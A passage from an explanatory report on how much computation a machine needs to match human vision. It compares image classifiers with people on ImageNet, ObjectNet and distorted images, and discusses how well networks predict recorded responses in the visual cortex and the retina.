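| One run per eye movement | 4–5 | About half |
| Images people can recognise | 10 | The same |
| Visible flicker, two frames per flash | 100 | 10 times |
| Retinal spikes in 0.83-millisecond steps | About 1,200 | 120 times |

The same classifier could therefore yield estimates that differ by a factor of about 300. The higher rates don't suit a classifier well, because running it 1,200 times a second would mean analysing almost the same picture over and over to produce a label that rarely changes. Ten runs a second is a reasonable rate if the machine only has to name objects, while millisecond steps make sense if it has to replace the retina's signals.

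Processing ten images a second also doesn't require finishing each one within 100 milliseconds. In the experiment by Kar et al., IT took 115–145 milliseconds to make an object's identity available, so with a new image every 100 milliseconds, the earlier areas would be working on the second image before IT had finished with the first. A machine can overlap its work in the same way, and its FLOP/s depend on how many images it completes per second.

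A single run of a video network can cover many frames. V-JEPA 2 takes 64 frames per run and processes them in pairs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) explains that when the input is a still image repeated 64 times, only one pair needs to be processed, which cuts the computation by a factor of 32. This shortcut isn't available for real video because the pairs differ.

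A machine can also use more than one frame rate. *ReGraph* (2026) describes a model with two streams, loosely based on the dorsal and ventral streams. The dorsal stream, which handles motion, receives 12 frames, each divided into 196 grey patches. The ventral stream receives 3 frames, each divided into 784 colour patches. Each stream therefore processes 2,352 patches, but the dorsal stream samples the scene four times as often.

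## How well a machine must do the task to count as matching people

A machine that names objects ten times a second must also name enough of them correctly to count as matching people. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith calls EfficientNet-B2 roughly human-level because its five guesses for an image include the correct ImageNet label about 95% of the time, as did those of the better of two human annotators. He doubts that this makes it as good as a person, so he multiplies the amount of computation the network uses by a human-level factor of 10, 100 or 1,000.

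### Why 95% on ImageNet is a weak yardstick

The human score of 95% and the machine's speed come from different activities. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the annotators labelled about one image a minute and took several minutes on some dog breeds and bird species. Carlsmith's network processes 600 images a minute. The annotators probably spent much of their time searching the list of categories, but they did not reach 95% by labelling images at a glance.

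The ImageNet challenge is a poor measure of everyday seeing. Confusing similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of the better human annotator's errors, but 7% of the errors of GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's.

ImageNet also has few categories and small pictures compared with what human vision handles. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly distinguish more than 10,000 categories, including ones as particular as "that one mug". A typical classifier receives about 150,000 numbers per picture (224 × 224 × 3), while about a million ganglion cells carry signals from the eye.

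Allowing five guesses hides some mistakes. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. Allowing one guess is too strict, because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mouse. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues allowed one guess but accepted any correct label, which meant reviewing about 40,000 images. They also trained five people, all co-authors, to do the task. The best person scored 97.3% and the best network 95.5%, which is close to a tie on a sample of 1,000 images. But on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person got more than 99% right and the best network 95%.

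Networks have since improved, and *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best ones exceed 97% on this kind of measure. Reviewers judged nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" to be correct answers and about 40% to be obviously wrong.

General multimodal models, which handle text as well as images, do not necessarily classify images better than specialised models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) corrected the labels of 625 categories and found that GPT-4o scored 82.4%, against 90.0% for EVA-02, a specialised classifier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. The score also understates the quality of its answers, because when annotators rechecked images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their corrected labels, they adopted or added its answer about half the time.

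### Unfamiliar photographs and distorted images

A network can do well on ImageNet partly by learning how photographers usually show things, such as a chair upright in a room. Shankar and colleagues therefore also tested people and networks on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way. All five people scored within one percentage point of their result on the original photographs, while the networks scored 5–8 points lower.

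Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately removed those habits by paying people to photograph household objects at home, with the object's position, the camera angle and the background chosen at random. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40–45 points lower on these pictures. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) narrowed the gap by cropping each picture to the object, so part of the drop came from clutter rather than strange angles. Some of the objects, including a tennis racket, are extremely hard for people to recognize too.

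Most of the ObjectNet gap has now closed. In 2020, the best network got 80% right within five guesses. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a network from Meta that gets 88.2% right with one guess on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 79.0% on all 313. It scores 85.4% on ImageNet. Choosing among 113 categories is easier than choosing among 1,000, but any remaining drop is far smaller than 40 points. The same network scores 92.6% on a set of natural photographs that had fooled earlier networks. On ImageNetV2 it still scores about 5 points lower than on ImageNet, compared with about 11 points lower for the best networks when that set appeared.

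It is harder to say whether 88.2% matches people. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) noted that researchers had not yet measured human performance on ObjectNet. People kept a clear lead for longer on a related test, recognising objects in unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that rotating computer-generated objects into such poses lowered networks' scores by 14.5–45.5 points. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited time to look still beat five leading vision networks, even though four of those networks had recognised every upright object, slightly better than people did.

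Networks caught up with people earlier on distorted images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as ones with added noise or reduced contrast. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people chose among 16 familiar categories. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets. People were more robust on five: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The short display limited recurrent processing, so people might have done better with more time.

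Adversarial examples are harder to compare, because someone designs them to fool a network. Suppose a network's score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can shift every value by one brightness level out of 256, in the direction that raises the score. This adds 150,000 × 0.01 = 1,500 to the score, although nobody would notice the difference in the image. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 4. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

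Carlsmith counted this weakness against the networks, but noted that it is an open question whether people have a similar one. Fixing it can create other weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly researchers trained a network to resist such attacks, the worse it performed under random distortions. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. A machine can therefore be more robust than people to one kind of change and less robust to another.

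### Making the same mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured how far their mistakes coincide with a quantity called error consistency:

**error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they agree on 84, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

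Higher accuracy made a network's errors more like people's on the five test sets where people were more robust, but not on the other 12. One network, Noisy Student, was much more accurate than people overall but shared few of their errors. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. Most networks gave similar answers to one another, even when their designs were very different. These results are from 2021, so they may not hold for current models.

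It would be unreasonable to require an error consistency of 1, because two people don't reach it either. The two ImageNet annotators labelled 204 of the same images. Both were right on 174 and both were wrong on 5, which gives an error consistency of about 0.23. The better annotator and GoogLeNet reached about 0.30 on a larger sample. There were few shared errors, and some come from mistakes in the answer key, so the difference may mean nothing. But these figures show no distinctively human pattern of errors on ImageNet. The pattern was much clearer in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, which didn't require participants to know dog breeds.

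### What each matching standard requires

Whether a machine matches people's accuracy depends on the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose a network gets 98% of ordinary views right and 60% of unusual ones, while a person gets 95% and 93%. If 5% of the views are unusual, the network averages 96.1% and the person 94.9%. If 20% are unusual, the network averages 90.4% and the person 94.6%.

| Matching standard | Average accuracy | Robustness | Errors |
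|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least as high as people's | Only to changes that the benchmark includes | Can differ |
| Behaviour | The same as people's, not higher | The same as people's | As similar as two people's |
| Response | Not tested directly | Only if the recordings include altered pictures | Similar if the recorded activity determines the choice |
| Mechanism | Should follow from a close enough copy | Should follow too | Should follow too |
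| Replacement | High enough for the rest of the brain to work normally | In all conditions the region meets | Those that arise within the region |

For his estimate, Carlsmith considers how well the machine performs and doesn't require it to make human mistakes, so it doesn't matter that CLIP errs more like a person than Noisy Student does. Performance on ObjectNet matters because people routinely have to recognise things from odd angles.

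### Visual tests on which people still lead

Current models do badly on some visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right in at least one of three attempts. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. The researchers had removed questions that were already easy for models, so these scores show that gaps exist but overstate how common they are.

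Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, had human reviewers select 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The questions require much more than naming objects, but the researchers attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception. In 20% of failures, the model had misidentified an object, a person or someone's role. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, so the gap is closing quickly.

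### Whether human limits lower the bar

A machine that only has to do as well as people can share their weaknesses, and this may save computation. For example, people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a machine could process the edges of the scene coarsely. Carlsmith's adjustment for image size already includes much of this saving. He divides a million ganglion cells by the classifier's 150,000 inputs to get a factor of about 7, which he rounds up to 10. Using the retina's 100 million photoreceptors instead would have given a factor of nearly 700. But people compensate for poor peripheral vision by moving their eyes, so a machine with the same limitation would have to look around as well.

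Illusions don't lower the bar in the same way. A machine that isn't fooled by an illusion meets the accuracy standard but fails the behaviour standard, which requires it to be fooled whenever people are. People can also often work out the right answer despite an illusion. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test on illusions and visual anomalies, people averaged 93.30%, while the best model scored 69.23%.

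Limited viewing time more clearly lowers the standard a machine must meet. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and networks beat them by more than 5 points on unaltered pictures. If the task covers only unaltered pictures seen that briefly, the human-level factor is 1 or less.

### The factors of 10, 100 and 1,000

The factor of 10 covers only the difference in image size, assuming that computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The factor of 100 is based on BiT-L, the network that reached 80% on ObjectNet in 2020, which needs roughly 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. For the factor of 1,000, Carlsmith added another factor of 10 for further improvement, a number he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air. He didn't consider it an upper limit.

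Recognizing more categories would not, by itself, add much computation. Carlsmith cites a generous estimate that people know 30,000 categories of object. A network with 1,000 features would need 30 million multiplications, each with an addition, to score all 30,000. That is about 3% of the computation EfficientNet-B2 already does, although telling similar objects apart might require better features.

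*Perception Encoder* lists ObjectNet scores for three sizes of SigLIP 2, a family of networks from Google, so the larger factors can be checked. These networks cut a picture into squares 16 pixels wide and use nearly every weight once per square. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of squares therefore gives a rough operation count. This counts each multiplication and its addition as one operation, as does the usual figure for EfficientNet-B2.

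| Weights | Squares | Operations per picture | Multiple of EfficientNet-B2 | ObjectNet, 113 categories | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 196 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| 0.3 billion | 576 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 170 | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 576 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 600 | 88.0% | 78.1% |

For recognising objects from odd angles, a factor between 100 and 1,000 seems a reasonable guess. Most of the improvement has occurred by the middle row, but without a human score on the same pictures, it's unclear which row is good enough.

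Training also matters, so the factor can fall over time. An older SigLIP network with the same number of weights and squares as the middle row scored 80.9%, so better training added 3.5 points without increasing the computation needed to run the network. EVA, a network with 17.5 billion weights, scored only 82.2%.

The factor is much less useful for tests where people still outperform machines. *KidVis* (2026), which covers visual tasks at a child's level, found that larger models did not improve in proportion to their size. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 2,900 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question and still failed almost half of them. An estimate for counting objects or judging whether a car will fit has to start from a machine that can do these tasks, because nobody knows what multiple of a classifier's computation would be enough.

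## Predicting neural responses as the criterion

Nobody has a full list of what the visual cortex does, so nobody can write a benchmark that covers everything it does. The response standard avoids this problem because researchers can measure how well a machine predicts a region's recorded activity (its response predictivity) without deciding what the activity is for.

### From pictures to a prediction

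The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show an animal a few thousand pictures and count how often each recorded neuron fires shortly after each picture appears.
2. Run a network on the same pictures and save the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. For each neuron, use most of the pictures to find the weighted sum of those units that best matches its spike counts.
4. Keep the weights fixed, predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

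Suppose the best match for one neuron is five times unit A plus three times unit B. If a new picture gives A an activity of 1 and B an activity of 4, the predicted count is 5 + 12 = 17 spikes. Researchers fit only the weights, here five and three, to the animal's neural responses. They leave the network itself unchanged, and it has usually been trained on photographs unrelated to the experiment.

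The last step is essential because a weighted sum of enough units can match almost anything. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) fitted about 25,600 weights for each neuron using fewer than 6,000 pictures. They therefore penalised solutions that used many units or scattered them across the image. Without these penalties, the model's score on new pictures fell from 52% to 33%.

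### The noise ceiling

A neuron's spike count usually varies even when the same picture is shown again. A model that receives only the picture can't predict this variation, so it shouldn't count as the model's error. Researchers estimate this noise by showing each picture several times and measuring how much the responses to it vary. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves the explainable variance. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get.

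Suppose a neuron's spike counts have a variance of 100, of which 40 is noise. The explainable variance is 60, so even a perfect model could predict only 60% of the total. If a model's predictions have a mean squared error of 70, it has predicted the other 30. Cadena and his colleagues' formula compares this with what was possible:

**share of explainable variance predicted = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) ÷ (total variance − noise variance)**

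This gives 1 − (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5. The model predicted 30% of the total variance, and 60% was explainable, so it scores 50%.

The same model can look better or worse depending on how researchers report the result. Many report correlations, which are roughly the square roots of these shares. The model's correlation with the recordings would be √0.3 ≈ 0.55, and the highest possible correlation would be √0.6 ≈ 0.77. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised correlation of 0.71, which describes the same performance as a score of 50%. Averaging also changes the raw figures for the same model and neuron. If researchers average each picture's responses over ten showings, the noise variance drops from 40 to 4 and the ceiling rises to 60 ÷ 64, or 94%.

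The ceiling is itself an estimate, and it can be too low. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed the common ways of calculating it. Most assume that, apart from noise, the response to a picture is the same every time, but a neuron may respond differently once the picture is familiar. The calculation then treats some of the signal as noise, which makes the model look closer to perfect than it is. This may be why models often score above the ceiling that one popular method produces. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which would be 0.55 to 0.71 in the example. They tested brain scans and scalp recordings rather than single neurons, so it's unclear how large the error is in the experiments described below.

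### About half of the explainable variance

A result from the later areas of the ventral stream made this approach popular. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They also ran thousands of small convolutional networks on the pictures. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks selected for recognition.

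The researchers then searched, without using neural data, for the network that was best at recognising objects. The resulting four-layer network did about as well as people on their test. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted 51.7% in V4, more than either the top or the bottom layer did. A network built only to name objects had therefore developed stages in the same order as the cortex.

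The unexplained half of the variance may matter less for recognition than it seems. Yamins and colleagues also made the comparison across whole populations of neurons, by checking which pairs of pictures produced similar patterns of activity. On this measure, the network's predictions came close to the noise ceiling.

Cadena and his co-authors did the equivalent experiment in V1. They showed two macaques 1,450 greyscale photographs and four texture-like versions of each, for 60 milliseconds apiece, and counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after each picture appeared. This fast pace mostly restricted the recordings to the first sweep of signals through the cortex. They compared four models:

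| Model | Explainable variance predicted in V1 |
|---|---|
| One filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| A bank of edge filters of different sizes and angles | 45.6% |
| A three-layer network fitted to the recordings | 49.8% |
| A layer of VGG-19, a network trained to name objects | 51.6% |

The edge filters, which represent the traditional account of V1, come within six percentage points of the best network. But of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers, the fifth predicted V1 best and the first reached only 31%, which suggests that V1 does more than a single round of filtering.

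These percentages apply to a selected group of neurons. The researchers recorded 307 neurons but lost 45 because some sessions were too short to repeat every picture. They dropped another 96 because the pictures accounted for less than 15% of the variance in those neurons' responses. In the remaining 166, the pictures accounted for 28.5% of the variance on average. The best network predicted about half of that, or about 15% of the total variance, even in neurons chosen for responding reliably. This kind of selection is common. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, which fits networks to mouse V1, kept 14,504 of 29,608 recorded neurons.

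A neuron that fails such a test may still respond to something the pictures didn't contain, or to the animal's own movements. Anyone who uses the score to represent all of V1 has to assume that the discarded neurons aren't doing anything much more demanding than the ones that passed.

### Brain-Score

Studies use different animals, pictures and ceilings, so it is hard to tell which network matches the brain best. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf (2020) argued for combining experiments from many laboratories into one suite of tests, so that a model has to account for a whole domain such as vision rather than one favourable dataset. The paper's example was Brain-Score, a public platform that tests networks uploaded by researchers against stored recordings.

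*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes an early version, which averaged four scores. Two measured how well the network predicted neural responses in V4 and IT. Each was the median correlation across neurons between predicted and recorded responses, with responses averaged from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The third score compared the network's choices with people's choices for the same pictures, and the fourth tested whether the network could predict when an object's category became available in IT.

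Brain-Score has since added tests for V1 and V2. MIT Quest, which develops it with the Swiss university EPFL, says it now covers dozens of datasets and has expanded to language. In 2026 it remains a standard reference for how closely a vision network matches the primate brain. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), for example, used it to rate 12 networks as models of biological object recognition. Researchers can also run hundreds of its networks in BERG, a program that simulates brain responses. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026), in *BBScore*, presented a similar, competing framework from Stanford with more than 60 network designs for images, video and language.

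Larger networks no longer seem to predict neural responses much better. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that scaling up networks trained on visual tasks kept making their behaviour more primate-like, but their match to neural activity levelled off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) have extended this work to more than 600 models and eight datasets in *scaling brain models*, and are also testing what happens when networks train on neural recordings.

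The plateau may mean that the networks have stopped becoming more brain-like, or that they already score close to the maximum the tests allow. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue for the second explanation, at least for the best-known recordings from IT, which *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) lists as Brain-Score's public IT test. Like Cao and Yamins, they judge a model against the differences between animals, so they would add a second ceiling based on how well one animal's neurons predict another's.

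As a hypothetical example, if a network predicts 54% of the explainable variance in one monkey and another monkey's neurons predict 60%, the network scores 54% against the noise ceiling but 90% against the other animal. Feather and colleagues report that networks have reached about 90% against another animal on those IT recordings. Matching another animal is a much easier standard than reaching the noise ceiling, but the best models still fall far short of it in one part of the monkey's frontal cortex.

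### Networks fitted to large recordings

Choosing to train a network to name objects involves a guess about what the visual cortex is for. Researchers can avoid this guess by training a network only on neural recordings, but that takes a lot of data. In Cadena's experiment, the network trained on V1 recordings needed all of the training pictures to reach its score, whereas VGG-19, which had been trained to name objects, did equally well with a fifth of them.

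Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded neural activity in mice watching natural videos. They trained one shared network on over 900 minutes of responses from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The network takes the video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size, and predicts each neuron's activity over time. For a new mouse, the researchers froze the shared part and fitted only the components that adapt it to that animal's viewpoint, behaviour and neurons.

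With less than 30 minutes of video from each of four new mice, the model reached a median normalised correlation above 0.65, or roughly 42% of the explainable variance. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to match this.

The more demanding tests used stimuli unlike anything in the training videos: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of dots that drift together. The shared network predicted responses to all of them better than the single-mouse networks did. For drifting stripes, it passed a correlation of 0.55, or about 30% of the explainable variance, after training on 16 minutes of natural video from the new animal. Wang and colleagues also ran a classic experiment on both the mouse and the model, measuring the angle that each neuron preferred. Among the most strongly tuned neurons, the two measurements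 typically differed by only 4 degrees.

These results don't show that the model could replace the mouse's visual cortex. The microscope tracked a calcium signal that rises when a neuron fires, and it sampled most neurons only six or seven times a second, so the model can't have learned when individual spikes occur. The recordings also covered only excitatory neurons, and the mice were passively watching a screen.

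### The case for the criterion

The argument for using response predictivity is that a region influences the rest of the brain mainly through the activity of its neurons. If a machine reproduced all of that activity for every possible stimulus, other regions could use its signals in every way they now use the real ones. Anyone estimating the coverage fraction could then set it to one instead of guessing. The argument is easiest to see in the retina, where the output neurons are known and researchers have fitted networks directly to their spikes.

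Supporters can apply the criterion without knowing what the region is for, as Feather and her co-authors emphasise. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain is built to predict its inputs, to save energy or to remove repetition from its signals, and a test based on any one of these principles would favour networks that follow it. A comparison with recordings doesn't depend on which principle is right or on how the network was trained. The networks in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents* learned to judge spatial properties, and they matched the ventral stream about as well as networks trained to name objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* found that networks trained only on human brain scans predicted several high-level visual areas about as well as the best task-trained networks.

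Researchers can also infer a region's task instead of guessing it, by training networks on many tasks and seeing which networks best predict the region's responses. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* uses this method to infer what V4 does. According to Trepka and colleagues, an earlier comparison of this kind found that networks that estimate the viewer's own movement were the best predictors of responses in the dorsal stream.

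Researchers still have to choose the stimuli, the neurons and the time window. Counting spikes over 100 milliseconds, for example, assumes that finer timing doesn't matter. These choices are guesses about how the region works, though less specific than the guess that its job is to name objects.

The criterion also covers functions that nobody has named. Yamins and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category perfectly but nothing else about the picture. This observer would score perfectly on a naming benchmark, yet it predicted IT significantly worse than their network did and predicted almost nothing in V4. The score also depends on whatever else those neurons encode, including the position and size signals described earlier, which a naming benchmark does not measure.

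Wang's model has weights that link each neuron to a shared network. The researchers used these weights to predict which visual area a neuron was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. They also sorted neurons into 11 types defined by shape with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. The model was trained without any anatomical information, so fitting the neurons' responses was enough to make the weights reflect real anatomical differences.

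This coverage includes only the functions that the stimuli engage. A model can lack any other function without scoring lower, as can happen when researchers test retinal models only with random flicker. Activity that doesn't repeat from one showing of a stimulus to the next counts as noise, even if it reflects something useful such as learning. A wider range of stimuli helps with the first problem, which is the main reason Wang's tests on new kinds of stimuli are worth more than a slightly higher score on natural video.

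A third advantage is that the score is graded. An estimator can measure how much of V4's explainable variance each network predicts, and so compare networks that are all far from perfect, whereas whether a network does the same job as V4 is open to dispute. Yamins and colleagues relied on this when they ranked thousands of networks, most of which were too poor at recognition to pass any test of equivalence. In principle, an estimator could also plot the score against the number of operations each network uses to see how much computation each further point requires. The plateau that EPFL reports suggests that the curve would soon flatten for networks trained on today's tasks, so extrapolating it to 100% would be little better than guesswork.

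### Pictures designed to drive neurons

A network could predict responses well only because its features happen to correlate with the brain's across ordinary pictures. In control experiments, researchers test for this by using the network to design a picture that should have a particular effect on a neuron, then showing it to the animal to see whether the effect occurs. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents these closed-loop experiments as a way to get beyond correlations.

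Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this in V4 in 2019. They built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image classifier, then adjusted the pixels of a new picture until the model predicted the strongest possible response. The resulting pictures looked like patches of repeating texture rather than objects. According to the Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019), these pictures made neurons fire 39% faster than the highest rate ordinary pictures had produced. The researchers also tried the harder task of exciting a single neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and largely succeeded for most of the neurons they tested.

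This would be very hard to do with a model that had only learned accidental regularities in the original pictures. In a later experiment in mouse V1, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started from the picture that best excites a neuron and used a model to design different-looking pictures that should also excite it strongly. Random alterations of the best picture, used as controls, produced only 55% as much activity as the designed pictures, even though they were closer to the best picture pixel by pixel. The model had therefore identified which changes affect the neuron's response and which don't.

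The V4 experiment also measured how accurate the predictions were. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the models were nearly 90% accurate on natural pictures but only about 54% accurate on the synthetic ones. The models predicted the size of a change in a neuron's response much less reliably than its direction. An estimator who wants a machine that works in place of V4 needs both figures, because a replacement would have to respond correctly to pictures that no one used to build it.

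## Neural networks fitted to recorded retinal responses

A model of the ganglion cells predicts everything the retina sends to the brain, unlike a model of V4, which predicts an intermediate stage of vision. In *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister (2025) treats the goal of retinal modelling as predicting how ganglion cells fire, given the light on the photoreceptors.

### One filter per cell

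The older linear-nonlinear (LN) model gives each ganglion cell a single filter, with a weight for every point of the image at each recent moment. The model multiplies the stimulus by these weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero, because a cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes. For example, it predicts that an ON cell with an equally weighted centre and surround won't fire whenever the surround brightens more than the centre.

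An LN model is easy to interpret because its filter is a picture of the stimulus the cell responds to most strongly. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, report that LN models work for some cell types and for simple stimuli such as uniform flicker, but fail on natural scenes. For example, a Y cell responds to a moving texture, but a single filter can't reproduce that response because it sums the texture's brightening and dimming, which cancel out. The best filter also changes with the stimuli used to fit it, because the retina adapts to them.

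Meister's standard model solves the Y cell problem by rectifying before it adds:

**ganglion cell signal = sum over bipolar cells of (weight × rectified bipolar signal)**

Each bipolar cell has its own filter. Without the rectification, these filters would combine into one, giving an LN model again. A fuller version adds amacrine cells, which also sum rectified signals. Meister argues that this one model, with different weights for different cells, accounts for responses to texture, direction, object motion and approach, and for motion anticipation and the timing of first spikes. He recalls that three peer reviewers of a report on a new visual phenomenon independently explained how the model would have predicted it.

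For some cells, a more complex model adds little. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* extended the LN model with a measure of how much brightness varies within the receptive field, which adds only one weight. On naturalistic movies, this raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by 32% for large OFF cells in marmosets and by 5–6% for parasol cells. It made no difference for OFF midget cells, possibly because natural scenes contain too little fine detail to vary much within their small receptive fields.

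### The three-layer network

In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) fitted a convolutional network's filters to recorded spikes. They showed isolated salamander retinas natural scenes and white noise, a checkerboard whose squares change brightness at random. The cells came from three tiger salamanders and were all OFF cells, according to the paper's NIPS reviews (2016).

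Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the dimensions of a version that Baccus's laboratory at Stanford used later. The input is a greyscale movie, 50 by 50 pixels and 40 frames long. Each frame covers 10 milliseconds, so the network receives the last 0.4 seconds.

| Layer | What each filter covers | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 × 15 pixels over 40 frames | 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 | 72,000 |
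| Second | 11 × 11 positions in all 8 first-layer channels | 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 | 7,744 |
| Output | Every second-layer unit | 1 per ganglion cell | 5,408 per cell |

The first two layers turn negative sums into zero. Only the first layer combines information from different moments.

The network uses about 85,000 weights to predict the responses of one ganglion cell, fewer than the 50 × 50 × 40 = 100,000 in a single LN filter covering the same input. Because all the cells share the network's first two layers, each further cell adds only 5,408 weights, whereas an LN model needs another 100,000-weight filter for each one.

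McIntosh and colleagues found that their network predicted responses to natural scenes almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allowed. It was markedly more accurate than LN models and generalised linear models, which also take a cell's recent spikes into account. Some reviewers thought the comparison unfair. The researchers had left out connections between cells, which generalised linear models can include and which earlier work had found important for accuracy. They also hadn't tested models with several rectified filters. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against single-filter models than for deep networks in particular. Virgili and Marre note that other kinds of model sometimes predict just as well.

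Baccus told Carlsmith that the model's correlation with a cell's response was about 85–90% as high as the correlation between the cell's own responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus. This ratio overstates how close the model is to perfect, because both recorded responses contain random noise and the model's prediction contains none. Suppose that the responses to two showings have a correlation of 0.8, and that the model's correlation with the response to a single showing is 0.7, which is 87.5% as high. A perfect model's correlation would be √0.8, or about 0.89. The model in this example reaches 0.7 ÷ √0.8 ≈ 0.78 of that maximum, so it predicts about 61% of the explainable variance.

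The same calculation affects Baccus's standard for success. He expects specialists to agree that a model has captured everything the retina sends to the brain if it matches the correlation between showings and reproduces the correlations between different cells. This standard works for a model that generates noisy spikes like the retina's, because such a model could score at most 0.8. But a noiseless prediction could score 0.8 and still miss a fifth of the explainable variance.

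### Effects that the network reproduced without training on them

Niru Maheswaranathan and others in the same group later trained the three-layer network only on natural movies and tested it on the artificial stimuli that physiologists use. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) report in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* that the network reproduced the retina's responses to eight classes of these stimuli. It fired a burst when a flash was missing from a regular series, and it fired earlier for stronger stimuli. Its response to a moving bar came sooner than the usual delay would allow, and it fired a large burst when the bar suddenly reversed. No earlier model had accounted for all four effects and also for responses to natural scenes.

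This is much better evidence than a high score on more natural movies would be, because the training data contained nothing like these stimuli.

Some of the network's internal units also responded like bipolar and amacrine cells, although the researchers had trained it only on ganglion cell spikes. Neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, sees only hints of similarity here. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he also regards adversarial examples as a strong warning that artificial networks work differently from human vision.

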